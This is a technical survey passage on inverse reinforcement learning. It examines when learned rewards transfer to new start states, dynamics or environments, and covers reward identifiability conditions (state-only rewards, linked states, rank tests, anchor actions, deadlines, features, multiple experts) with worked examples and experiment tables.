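In the simplest test, a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane, and the learner sees four demonstrations. Szot and colleagues trained new policies from scratch with each learned reward, starting either in the original starting region or outside it. They compared BC-IRL with AIRL, guided cost learning, an exact maximum-entropy method that divides the plane into cells, and f-IRL, which matches the expert's distribution over states. All five methods learned state-only rewards. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over three runs, with standard errors.

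| Method | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

The evidence for overfitting is clearest for f-IRL, which worked from the old starts but failed by a wide margin from the new ones. AIRL's average shows the same pattern, but its standard error is larger than the average. The exact method did about as well from the new starts as from the old, so its results give little evidence that the maximum-entropy objective is at fault. With guided cost learning, the policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal, but a new policy trained on the finished reward did not, even from the old starts, so the change of starts can't explain the failure.

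AIRL's flat reward slowed training from the new starts but did not keep the agent from getting near the goal. After 15 million training steps instead of 5 million, the agent came within 0.08 of the goal, as close as it had come from the old starts. All four demonstrations end at the goal, so the reward peaks near there, and an agent that explores long enough will find the peak. Transfer loss would therefore be small, because it measures the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

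Szot and colleagues ran a harder test with a robot arm. They supplied 100 demonstrations of reaching for points inside a cube with 20 cm sides, then used the learned rewards to train new policies for goals in larger cubes. With 40 cm sides, only one goal in eight fell inside the original cube, but policies trained on AIRL's reward still succeeded 94% of the time, against 100% for BC-IRL. With 55 cm sides, only about 5% of goals fell inside the original cube, and success fell to 34% for AIRL and 76% for BC-IRL. AIRL's original policy achieved 38% there without retraining, so training a new policy on AIRL's reward no longer had any advantage over reusing the old one.

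BC-IRL's success has not been shown to extend to new dynamics, because the tests by Szot and colleagues vary starts and goals but not the transition law. On the plane, its reward is shaped like a bowl centred on the goal, which guides the agent well as long as the direct path is open. When they added an obstacle, BC-IRL had to learn a lopsided reward to lead the agent around it. That reward could mislead the agent if the obstacle moved.

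### Telling poor coverage from shaping

Shaping can't explain a failure that appears when only the starting state changes. Because the transition law is the same, an agent that optimised any reward in the feasible set would also act as the expert would from the new starting states. If the trained agent acts differently, either the learned reward never fitted the expert's policy in those states or the optimiser didn't fully optimise the reward.

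In the two-state example, by contrast, coverage was complete and the log-policy reward still failed.

An experimenter can therefore separate the two causes, poor coverage and shaping, by changing one thing at a time. To test for poor coverage, they can change the start states and keep the transition law the same. To test for shaping, they can change the transition law in states with many demonstrations, as long as the agent stays in such states. New demonstrations from the states the original ones missed, recorded in the old environment, can fix poor coverage but can't remove shaping.

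A change in the transition law often sends the agent into unfamiliar states, as it did with the ant. The experimenter then cannot identify the cause of a poor score from the score alone, and has to check which states the agent visited and whether the expert had visited them.

### Learning with the wrong transition law

So far the learner could practise in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. A carmaker can't do that if it has recordings from one car and trains its software on another. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), Viano, Huang and colleagues analysed how much harm this does. Their learner knows how often the expert visited each state, but it knows only its own transition law. It assigns rewards to states so that its policy visits each state in its own environment as often as the expert did in the original one.

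Let D be the distance between the two transition laws. To compute it, add up the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total, which is at most 2. If the true rewards lie between −R and R, the loss compared with a learner whose demonstrations came from its own environment is at most

γRD/(1 − γ)².

If the expert is optimal and the learner can match its visits exactly, the learner collects the same true reward as the expert did, which is the best achievable value in the expert's environment. With demonstrations from its own environment, the learner would collect the best achievable value there instead. The loss is the difference between these two values, and it can't be large if the transition laws are close. Sometimes no policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's visits, and Viano and colleagues give an exact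 criterion for when one can.

They suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 90D, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires D to be at most 0.011. This is a strict requirement, since the simulator can misplace no more than about half a percent of the probability for any action in any state.

The actual loss can be far smaller. Swapping the two actions in the two-state example gives the largest possible distance, D = 2, but a learner that matched the expert's state visits in the swapped environment would choose action 0 with probability 0.711 and lose nothing.

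An example from Viano and colleagues shows how the loss arises. From the starting state, a good action leads to a state worth 1 per step forever, and a bad action leads to a state worth −1 per step forever. In the expert's environment, the good action instead leads to the bad state 10% of the time. In the learner's environment, it always works. To match how often the expert visits each state, the learner has to choose the bad action 10% of the time, deliberately reproducing the expert's accidents. With γ = 0.9, it collects 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. The bound that Viano and colleagues call tight allows a loss of 18 here, the full difference between the best and worst policies.

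Their robust variant trains the learner with an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst move available. The learner adjusts the reward until the visits that the two produce together match the expert's, and afterwards it keeps only its own policy. In the example, setting α = 0.9 makes the opponent produce the 10% of bad outcomes, so the learner can always choose the good action and the loss disappears. In general, though, this protection weakens the guarantee, because the bound grows by 2(1 − α)R/(1 − γ)². The method also returns a policy for the learner's own environment, so it doesn't determine which feasible reward to use in a third environment.

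Viano and colleagues tested the standard and robust versions on four grids with a separate reward for each cell, and on a fifth with a neural-network reward. Each move had some chance of landing on a random cell instead of the intended one. They varied this chance from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. The standard version's return fell as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust version's stayed closer to the best achievable return. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse. The robust version also did better in a similar test with continuous states and actions.

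The published curves somewhat overstate how well the robust version works in practice, because they show the best of four values of α, and picking the best requires the true reward. Viano and colleagues advise users to estimate the expert's transition law and set 1 − α to about half the distance between that estimate and the learner's transition law. If 1 − α is too small, the loss again grows in proportion to the mismatch, but if it is too large, the loss increases only a little.

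### Newer tests with neural rewards

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) tested neural-network rewards on four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator, changing the dynamics and the goal together. The learner was trained on full expert trajectories for some combinations of dynamics and goal, then tested on a new combination whose dynamics and goal had each appeared in training, but not together.

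ConTraIRL learns separate representations of a state for the dynamics and the goal. Its reward is high when both representations resemble the expert's at the same stage of the task. In new combinations of dynamics and goal, it reached 93% to 97% of the expert's return, compared with 50% to 57% for TraIRL, an earlier method with a single shared representation. When Gui and colleagues varied only the dynamics, both methods reached at least 96%.

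But by default, the learners also received 20% of the states from one expert trajectory recorded in the target environment. In Gui and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment, ConTraIRL achieved 95% of the expert's return with 20% of the states, 53% with 10%, 27% with 5%, and 4% with none. Without target states, none of the three other methods did better than 6%. This suggests that poor coverage caused the failures, since the extra states show where an expert goes under the target dynamics, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

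The ConTraIRL experiments also don't directly test maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, because the method maximises the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's and doesn't model an entropy-regularised expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does assume such an expert and compares fixed with varied training dynamics, but only for finitely many states and rewards that are linear in known features.

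### Diagnosing a failed transfer

Several causes can be present at once, so it makes sense to rule out failed optimisation before blaming the reward.

- If the learned reward scores a known good trajectory in the new environment above what the agent actually does, optimisation has failed. Longer training may help, as it did for AIRL on the plane. If a new policy can't learn the task in the old environment either, the problem began before the transfer.
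- Poor coverage is likely if the agent succeeds from the demonstrated starts and fails from others under the same transition law. Demonstrations from the missing states should then improve the result.
- An agent that repeats the expert's old actions in familiar states, although those actions now lead elsewhere, probably has a shaped reward. To check, refit the reward from different initial weights. If the fits agree in the old environment and lead to different behaviour in the new one, the demonstrations have not settled the reward. Agreement between the fits proves little, since they may share the same shaping.
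- Mismatched dynamics can make the agent do badly in the environment where it learned the reward, even if it visits each state as often as the expert did. Deliberate moves into places that the expert reached only by accident are a further sign. Comparing the expert's recorded transitions with the learner's transition law tests this directly.

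## Restricting the form of the reward

An assumption about the reward can determine the numbers v(s) that demonstrations from a single environment leave open, but it must exclude every shaping term except a constant, and the true reward must satisfy it. The first condition depends on the environment, and a learner can often check it before collecting any data. The second depends on the expert, and the data can contradict the assumption only in some cases.

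### Rewards that depend only on the state

The most common assumption is a state-only reward. By Theorem 1, every feasible reward has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')], and a state-only reward must give the same number for every action in a state. Comparing an action a with a fixed reference action a₀ in the same state cancels v(s) and leaves

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ (E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀]).

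The observer knows the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is linear in v. Cao and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that some state-only reward fits the expert if and only if a single v solves these equations for all states and actions. If the reward doesn't depend on the action, the expert can prefer one action to another only because of the states it leads to, so its preferences between actions reveal the relative values of states.

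This fixes the two-state example. The expert chose action 1 with probability 0.711 in both states, so the log-odds are 0.9. Action 1 leads to state 1 and action 0 to state 0, so both equations become 0.9 = 0.9 × (v(1) − v(0)), which gives v(1) − v(0) = 1. With v(0) = 0, the reward is −1.24 in state 0 and −0.24 in state 1, whichever action we use to compute it. Adding 1.24 to both gives the true reward, 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. The transfer loss after the swap falls to zero.

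AIRL, the adversarial method from the maze and ant experiments, aims at the same result without needing the transition law. It keeps the classifier that returns the log-policy reward, but splits f̂ into a state-only reward and a shaping term:

f̂(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Training adjusts g and h together. It also improves the learner's policy π with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using f̂ − log π(a|s) as the reward.

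If training succeeds completely, f̂ still equals log π(a|s), which is Q(s,a) − V(s) when λ = 1. If transitions are deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as f̂. Fu and colleagues prove that g must then equal r and h equal V, up to constants, if the environment's states are linked in the sense explained below.

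Fu and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to random transitions. The target log π(a|s) doesn't depend on the next state, but γh(s') generally does, so the split classifier can't reach its ideal output. For this case, they suggest treating f̂ as a single-sample estimate of Q − V, a reasonable heuristic that has no guarantee.

Two theorems motivate restricting g to the state. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward is state-only and that the environment has linked states. Any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy there is then supposed to give the correct policy under every transition law. Theorem 5.2 is the converse, that a reward giving the correct policy under every transition law must be state-only. Its proof is the earlier counterexample with states S, A and B, where a reward for the action failed once the actions were swapped.

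The converse is too strong as stated, because potential shaping defined on the move from s to s' also leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every transition law. The converse does hold for rewards of the form f(s,a), which must equal the true reward up to a constant.

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward without adversarial training. It adjusts the reward until the policy that is optimal for it visits each state as often as the expert does, and it uses no separate network for h. Its transfer guarantee relies on Theorem 5.1, so any gap in that theorem is also a gap in the guarantee.

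### Linked states and the exact test

Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Their condition is that every state is linked to every other.

The example of a robot on a chequered floor shows why some such condition is necessary. If the robot must move one tile up, down, left or right at every step, it alternates between white and black tiles whatever it does. White tiles are then linked only to white ones, and black only to black. With γ = 0.9, a learner can add 0.9 to the reward of every white tile and subtract 1 from every black one without changing the robot's behaviour. From a white tile, the robot gains 0.9 and then loses 0.9 × 1, so the changes cancel. But if the robot can stand still in the new environment, it can collect the extra 0.9 at every step by waiting on any white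 tile. Restricting the reward to be state-only doesn't rule out the altered reward, which is state-only like the true one. If the expert had been able to stand still during the demonstrations, each tile would have been linked to its neighbours and the problem would not have arisen.

Linked states are not sufficient, however. The proof of Theorem 5.1 correctly shows that the leftover potential Φ must have the same expected next-state value under every action in a given state, but it then concludes that Φ has the same value at every possible next state. This follows if each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, two actions can give the same expected value of Φ even though Φ differs among the possible next states.

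Cao and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, an environment with one action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the expert takes that action with probability 1 whatever the reward is, so its behaviour carries no information about the reward. More actions don't necessarily help. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state is worth 10 more than the others, but every action is equally likely to reach it, so the expert chooses evenly among its actions, as it would if all states were worth the same.

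Cao and colleagues prove in Corollary 3 that, if some state-only reward fits, it is identified up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions v whose expected next-state value is the same for all actions in every state. This can be checked with a matrix that has one row, P(·|s,a) − P(·|s,a₀), for each state s and each action a other than the reference action a₀. The condition holds exactly when the rank of the matrix is |S| − 1. In the two-state example both rows are (−1, 1), so the rank is 1, as required. In Kim and colleagues' environment every row is zero, and with a single action there are no rows, so the rank is 0 in both cases.

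By Corollary 4, linked states are enough in two cases. In the first, transitions are deterministic. Each row then contains one 1 and one −1, so v must be equal at the two corresponding states and, through the links, at every state in the environment. In the second, every state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as it has possible next states. Combinations of these actions can isolate each next state, as deterministic actions would.

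An environment can also pass the test too narrowly to be useful. Suppose each action in the two-state example reaches its intended state only 51% of the time. The log-odds shrink to 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.018, and the expert picks action 1 about 50.4% of the time. The reward is still identified in theory, but an error of 0.01 in the estimated log-odds becomes an error of 0.56 in v(1) − v(0), whose true value is 1. Cao and colleagues recommend judging this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest singular value of the equations to the second smallest. The smallest can't be used because the constants always make it zero.

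### Is the rank of P − I enough?

Two later papers replace linked states with a condition on one matrix. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to every state under the expert's policy, I the identity matrix, and |S| the number of states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient.

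The difference b(s) between the learned and the true reward must equal γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for every action. Averaging over the expert's actions gives b = (γP − I)Φ. If P − I has rank |S| − 1, only constant Φ satisfy (P − I)Φ = 0, and the papers let γ approach 1 to conclude that Φ and b are constant.

But this conclusion requires b to be zero, and b is unknown. Any Φ satisfies the averaged equation for some b. The averaging has removed the useful constraint that b must be the same for every action. For γ below 1, the rank condition also doesn't apply directly, because γP − I always has full rank.

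The one-action environment confirms that the condition is not sufficient. Suppose it has two states and its action leads to either with probability ½. The rows of P − I are then (−½, ½) and (½, −½), so the matrix has rank 1, which equals |S| − 1. The environment satisfies the condition, yet every state-only reward fits the expert's behavior.

The condition is not necessary either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a three-state matrix as a case where the states are linked but AIRL must fail. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability one third, and the agent never leaves the outer two. The rank of P − I is 1 instead of 2. If one action with random outcomes produces this matrix, the reward is not identified. Suppose instead that the middle state offers three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert chooses each with equal probability.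 The reward is then identified up to a constant by Corollary 4, but P is unchanged, so no condition on P alone can distinguish the two environments.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the rank when the dynamics are unknown. The second paper addresses this with random matrix theory, assuming that each row of P is drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions over next states. One singular value of P − I is zero and, as the number of states grows, the others come within roughly |S|^(−1/4) of 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this result. An extension allows for a limited number of obstacles, although the singular values in a simulated maze moved further from 1 as the barriers widened.

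All of this concerns P, so it doesn't repair the argument. A transition matrix with only positive entries always passes the rank test, even if it comes from a single action. The random draws also allow a jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot usually moves only to nearby states. From the rank result, Zhang and colleagues infer that AIRL's poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it. They recommend recovering the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data, and training in the new environment with one that reuses old data. That may be good advice, but the rank condition doesn't support it.

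The condition becomes sufficient if we also assume that every state has an action that leaves the agent where it is, so that the identity matrix describes a real action. The expected value of Φ after that action is Φ(s), so it must be Φ(s) after every other action too. Averaging over the expert's actions then gives PΦ = Φ, or (P − I)Φ = 0, with no unknown b. If P − I has rank |S| − 1, Φ is constant.

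### When actions carry costs

A state-only reward can't penalize fuel use, effort or wear unless the state records them. If the true reward penalizes them, the equations for v sometimes have no solution, which shows that the state-only assumption is false.

Suppose that action 1 in the two-state example carries a penalty of 0.5, but only in state 0. The expert now takes it with probability 0.674 in state 0 and 0.773 in state 1. A state-only reward would need v(1) − v(0) = 0.81 to match the first probability and 1.36 to match the second, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest falling back on the least-squares solution for v and inserting it into Theorem 1, which gives a feasible reward that depends on the action as little as possible in the least-squares sense. Here that reward gives action 1 a penalty of 0.25 in state 0 and a bonus of 0.25 in state 1. It fits the expert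 perfectly, but it halves the true penalty in state 0 and adds a bonus in state 1 that the true reward doesn't have.

An action penalty can also go entirely undetected. Suppose action 1 carries a penalty of 1.8 in both states, and the reward in state 1 is still 1 higher than in state 0. The penalty outweighs the benefit of reaching state 1, so the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.289 in both states. The two equations agree on v(1) − v(0) = −1, so a state-only reward fits exactly, but it makes state 0 better than state 1. The learner has attributed the expert's avoidance of state 1 to the state's reward, when the penalty on action 1 caused it.

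If the actions then swap effects, action 0 leads to state 1 without a penalty. The agent with the state-only reward takes action 1 most of the time, incurring a penalty to reach the worse state.

| Reward used after the swap | Chance of action 1 | Discounted true reward from state 0 | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.063 | 7.30 | 0 |
| Log-policy reward | 0.289 | 1.20 | 2.44 |
| State-only reward | 0.711 | −10.20 | 13.83 |

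The false restriction does far more damage than the log-policy reward, even though it passed every check that the data allowed.

A violation is undetectable exactly when it equals a state-only reward plus a shaping term. How many violations are detectable depends mainly on the number of actions. There are |S| × (|A| − 1) equations, and when the reward is identified, |S| − 1 of them determine v. The remaining |S| × (|A| − 2) + 1 are checks. With two actions there is only one check, regardless of the number of states. The random environments of Fu and colleagues, with 16 states and 4 actions, have 33 checks.

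When the probabilities are estimated, the equations never hold exactly, so the learner has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce. When the environment is too large to write out the equations, the closest substitute is to fit one reward that depends on states and actions and another that depends only on states, then compare how well each reproduces the expert's behaviour. On the half-cheetah, AIRL's state-only version scored about half as much as its state-action version. A true reward that penalises actions would produce such a gap, but optimisation problems could too.

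### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists study the same expert using dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent receives a random private bonus for each option at each step instead of an entropy bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models produce identical behaviour if λ = 1 and the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. It also presents the anchor-action assumption, a restriction that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar used in 2002. Under this assumption, the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state.

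Let a_s be that action in state s. Theorem 1 then gives one equation per state,

v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a_s] = f(s,a_s) − λ log π(a_s|s),

with everything on the right known. For γ below 1 these equations always have exactly one solution. The learner recovers v and the whole reward, including the constant, and the other actions may carry any costs. Neither linked states nor varied actions are necessary.

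The data can never contradict the reward assumed for the anchor action, because there are as many equations as unknowns. An anchor is therefore only as reliable as the outside evidence for its reward in every state, such as a known wage or a metered fuel cost. Calling an action "doing nothing" does not justify setting its reward to zero everywhere. In the original two-state example, the true reward of action 0 in state 1 is 1. Setting the action's reward to zero in both states gives v(0) = v(1) and a reward of 0.9 for action 1. This is the log-policy reward plus a constant, and it has the same transfer loss of 3.80.

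### A constant reward and a deadline

If the expert works to a deadline, its policy changes as time runs out, and these changes carry information about the reward. The expert's last choice reflects the immediate reward and whatever it receives for the final state, while its earlier choices also reflect the rewards it expects at later steps. To learn from comparing these choices, the learner must assume that the reward is time-homogeneous, meaning the same at every step.

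Without that assumption, the deadline doesn't help, because the learner can choose a separate function v for each step and every choice fits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite environments to very general state and action spaces, where the reward is also unconstrained on state-action pairs that the expert almost surely never visits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the feasible set with a deadline as a linear system and considers other restrictions, such as requiring the reward to be sparse or have low rank.

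Kim and colleagues analysed the time-homogeneous case for deterministic transitions. When all paths start from the same state, each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer can recover the totals up to a common constant, which they call weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward of each state and action up to a constant, and it requires paths varied enough to determine these individual rewards from the totals.

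Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and any known terminal reward g, which depends on the state where the expert ends. They work backwards from the deadline at step T.

1. The policy at the last decision gives f(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γE[g(s')], where v(s) is the value of state s with one decision left. Only v is unknown.
2. The same rearrangement at each earlier step expresses that step's value through v, the next step's value and known quantities. It holds for every action, including ones the expert seldom takes.
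3. Following any fixed sequence of actions from the starting state gives the starting value as a known number plus Σ n(s)v(s). Here n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s before the deadline.
4. The starting value is the same whichever sequence we follow. Each pair of sequences with different visits therefore gives an equation for v.

These equations identify the reward up to a constant if two conditions hold. *Full access* means that the agent can be in any state after exactly T − 1 steps. *Full action rank* means that the visit vectors n from all action sequences span |S| dimensions. Given full access, full action rank is also necessary. The chequered floor does not have full access, because after any fixed number of steps the robot can only be on one colour.

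Cao and colleagues illustrate the conditions with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. It can return to A in two steps (via B) or three (via C and B). These are the visits to each state on three paths of seven states, ignoring discounting.

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
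| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows differ by one visit to C in place of one to B, so comparing those paths determines v(C) − v(B). The last two rows differ by one visit to A in place of one to C, so comparing them determines v(A) − v(C). These two values give all the differences in v, which determine the reward up to a constant.

A horizon of seven is long enough here because the two return times, 2 and 3, have no common factor. More generally, suppose transitions are deterministic, the starting state has return times R and R' with no common factor, and every state is at most d steps from the start. Then any horizon of at least d + RR' is long enough. If the agent can stay in the starting state, d + 1 is enough. The same bounds hold for random transitions if each state has as many linearly independent actions as possible next states.

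In the two-state example, the learner can infer from two decisions that the reward depends only on the state, without assuming it. With no terminal reward, an expert that found one action more rewarding in itself would prefer that action at the last step. This expert chooses evenly there, so neither action is more rewarding in itself. At the first step, the expert prefers action 1 by 0.9, so state 1 must be worth 1 more than the other state.

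The assumption fails badly if the deadline isn't real. Suppose someone cuts recordings of an ongoing expert into pieces of length T and treats each cut as a deadline with no terminal reward. The expert's policy is the same at every step, and the log-policy reward explains this perfectly because it gives every state a value of zero at every step, so the time remaining makes no difference. If the environment meets the two conditions, this is the only explanation up to a constant, so the method returns it with a formal guarantee of uniqueness and no equation is violated. The warning sign is that the demonstrated behaviour doesn't change as the supposed deadline approaches. Detecting such a change takes many complete runs, because each run includes each distance from the end only once.

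### Rewards built from known features

Practitioners often restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ(s,a), as in the taxi study, which used 22 features. The possible rewards form a linear space F with at most one dimension per feature. The shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s')] form another linear space, U, with one dimension per state. If one reward in F fits the expert, another reward in F also fits exactly when the difference between them lies in U. The reward is therefore identified up to a constant when the overlap of F and U contains only constants. If F also contains no nonzero constant reward, only one reward fits.

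State-only rewards are the special case with one feature for each state. For them, checking the overlap amounts to applying Cao and colleagues' Corollary 3. For other features, the learner can put the feature columns next to the |S| columns that span U and look for combinations of columns that sum to zero. Each such combination gives a reward that the features can express but that can't be detected from the demonstrations.

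Having few features makes an overlap less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the two-state example, two natural features are being in state 1 and choosing action 1, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. The expert's log-odds for action 1 are 0.9θ₁ + θ₂, and the demonstrations determine only that this sum equals 0.9. The true weights (1, 0) fit, but so do (0, 0.9), which give the log-policy reward up to a constant. Going from the first pair to the second subtracts 1 for being in state 1 and adds 0.9 for choosing the action that leads there, which is a shaping term made entirely from the two features. Features that measure progress are risky for the same reason. The discounted drop in distance to a goal is a shaping term, so the demonstrations can't determine its weight, and that weight may matter in a new environment.

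Removing the action feature leaves θ₁ = 1 as the only solution, but if the true reward includes a penalty for the action, removing the feature creates the hidden error described above. Adding features makes it more likely that the true reward is included, but it also tends to enlarge the overlap. Using a second environment can shrink the overlap while keeping all the features.

If the true reward lies outside F, usually no choice of weights reproduces the expert's policy, and the fitting procedure returns the most likely approximation. The stopping rule doesn't detect this, because the procedure stops when the policy's feature totals match the expert's, which can happen even with the wrong features. In the taxi problem, a fitted model could predict the right number of interstate miles and hard left turns but place both in the wrong parts of the city. A better check is to compare the fitted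 and observed action probabilities in each state.

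## Observing the same expert in several environments

Observing the expert in a second environment can resolve ambiguities about the reward that we would otherwise resolve by assuming restrictions on its form. Suppose a driver takes a bridge every morning, either because she likes the bridge or because she likes where it leads. If roadworks redirect the bridge to another part of town and she keeps taking it, she likes the bridge. If she switches to a tunnel that leads to the old destination, she wanted the destination.

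In one environment, the expert's choices reveal only differences in Q(s,a), which mixes immediate and future reward. A second environment with a different transition law or discount factor changes only the future part. But the expert's value function also depends on the transition law and discount factor, so the learner now has two unknown value functions instead of one. In what follows, the learner knows both policies, both transition laws, both discount factors and λ exactly.

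### Two value functions and one reward

Number the environments 0 and 1. Theorem 1 holds in each, with its own policy, value function, discount factor and transition law:

f(s,a) = λ log π₀(a|s) + v₀(s) − γ₀E₀[v₀(s')]

f(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')].

The reward on the left is the same, so subtracting one line from the other removes it:

(v₀(s) − γ₀E₀[v₀(s')]) − (v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]) = λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

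The learner knows the right-hand side. Each state-action pair gives one such equation, so the system has |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns.

Two solutions of a linear system always differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the right. Here that means a pair of functions w₀ and w₁ with

w₀(s) − γ₀E₀[w₀(s')] = w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] for every s and a.

Constant solutions always exist. If w₀ is c everywhere, w₁ can be c(1 − γ₀)/(1 − γ₁). Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has a constant w₀ or a constant w₁, which makes the other constant too. In that case the equations for v₀ determine it up to a constant, and inserting it into Theorem 1 gives the reward up to a constant, which is their Theorem 2. The theorem also allows for those equations to have no solution, which means that no single reward explains both policies.

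In the two-state example, the expert's log-odds for action 1 are 0.9 before the swap and −0.9 after it. Write d₀ and d₁ for the value of state 1 minus the value of state 0 in each environment. Neither policy depends on the state, so comparing the two states under the same action gives d₀ = d₁. Comparing the two actions in the same state gives

0.9 − 0.9d₀ = −0.9 + 0.9d₁,

where each side is the immediate reward of action 1 minus that of action 0. The only solution is d₀ = d₁ = 1, which makes both sides zero. The result is the same reward that the state-only assumption gave, equal to the true one up to a constant, but this time the learner has found out that the reward ignores the action without having to assume it.

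The method also recovers the hidden penalty that made the state-only restriction fail. When action 1 carries a penalty of 1.8 in both states, the log-odds are −0.9 before the swap and −2.7 after it. The equation becomes −0.9 − 0.9d = −2.7 + 0.9d, so d = 1 and each side equals −1.8, the true penalty.

### The rank condition

Checking the definition of value-distinguishing directly would mean searching through all pairs of functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces this search with a calculation using two kinds of matrix, each with one row per state-action pair and one column per state.

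- E has a 1 in the column of the row's own state and zeros elsewhere, so Ev lists v(s).
- P₀ and P₁ hold the next-state probabilities in the two environments, so P₀v lists E₀[v(s')].

The product (E − γP₀)v is therefore the shaping term that v produces in environment 0. Place the matrices for the two environments side by side. If the discount factor is the same in both, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

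rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1.

If the discount factors differ, each half of the matrix uses its own. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It can't reach 2|S|, because constants always solve the system with zeros on the right-hand side. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, constants are the only solutions. If it is lower, some other change to the reward also leaves the expert's behavior unchanged in both environments. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's geometric version, the condition holds when the shaping subspaces of the two environments have only the constants in common.

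For the two-state example with normal and swapped actions and γ = 0.9, the matrix is as follows.

| State, action | E − γP₀, state 0 | E − γP₀, state 1 | E − γP₁, state 0 | E − γP₁, state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

In every row, the first two entries add up to 0.1 and so do the last two. The fourth column is therefore the sum of the first two minus the third, so the rank is at most 3. If weights a, b and c combine the first three columns into zero, the third row requires b = 0.9a and the first requires c = −0.1a. The fourth row then becomes 0.18a = 0, so all three weights are zero and the rank is exactly 3. This equals 2|S| − 1, so the condition holds.

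With equal discount factors, the condition also sets a minimum on how much the transition laws must differ. If a potential has the same expected next-state value under both laws for every state and action, its shaping term is the same in both environments, so observing the expert in both cannot reveal it. Each state-action pair whose transition probabilities change rules out at most one dimension of such potentials, so at least |S| − 1 pairs must change. In the two-state example, redirecting one action in one state would be enough. In a building with a thousand cells, at least 999 pairs must change, so one wet patch of floor would leave almost all of the ambiguity in the reward.

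Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on exact policies and transition laws. They drew 100 sets of random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, or 2 × 18 − 1, every time. This is weak evidence about realistic environments because random matrices differ everywhere. Their test on a grid of 100 cells is more informative. In the grid, an agent moves as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise lands on a random neighbouring cell. The true reward included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left, so a method that assumes the reward depends only on the state would have been wrong. Two experts with α = 0.4 and α = 0.2 satisfied the condition, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

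The pseudocode from Rolland and colleagues reverses the sign of the value terms, so implementers should compute the final reward with the formula in Theorem 1. The pseudocode also inverts a matrix that has no inverse when the rank is 2|S| − 1, a problem that a standard least-squares solver avoids.

### Two discount factors in one environment

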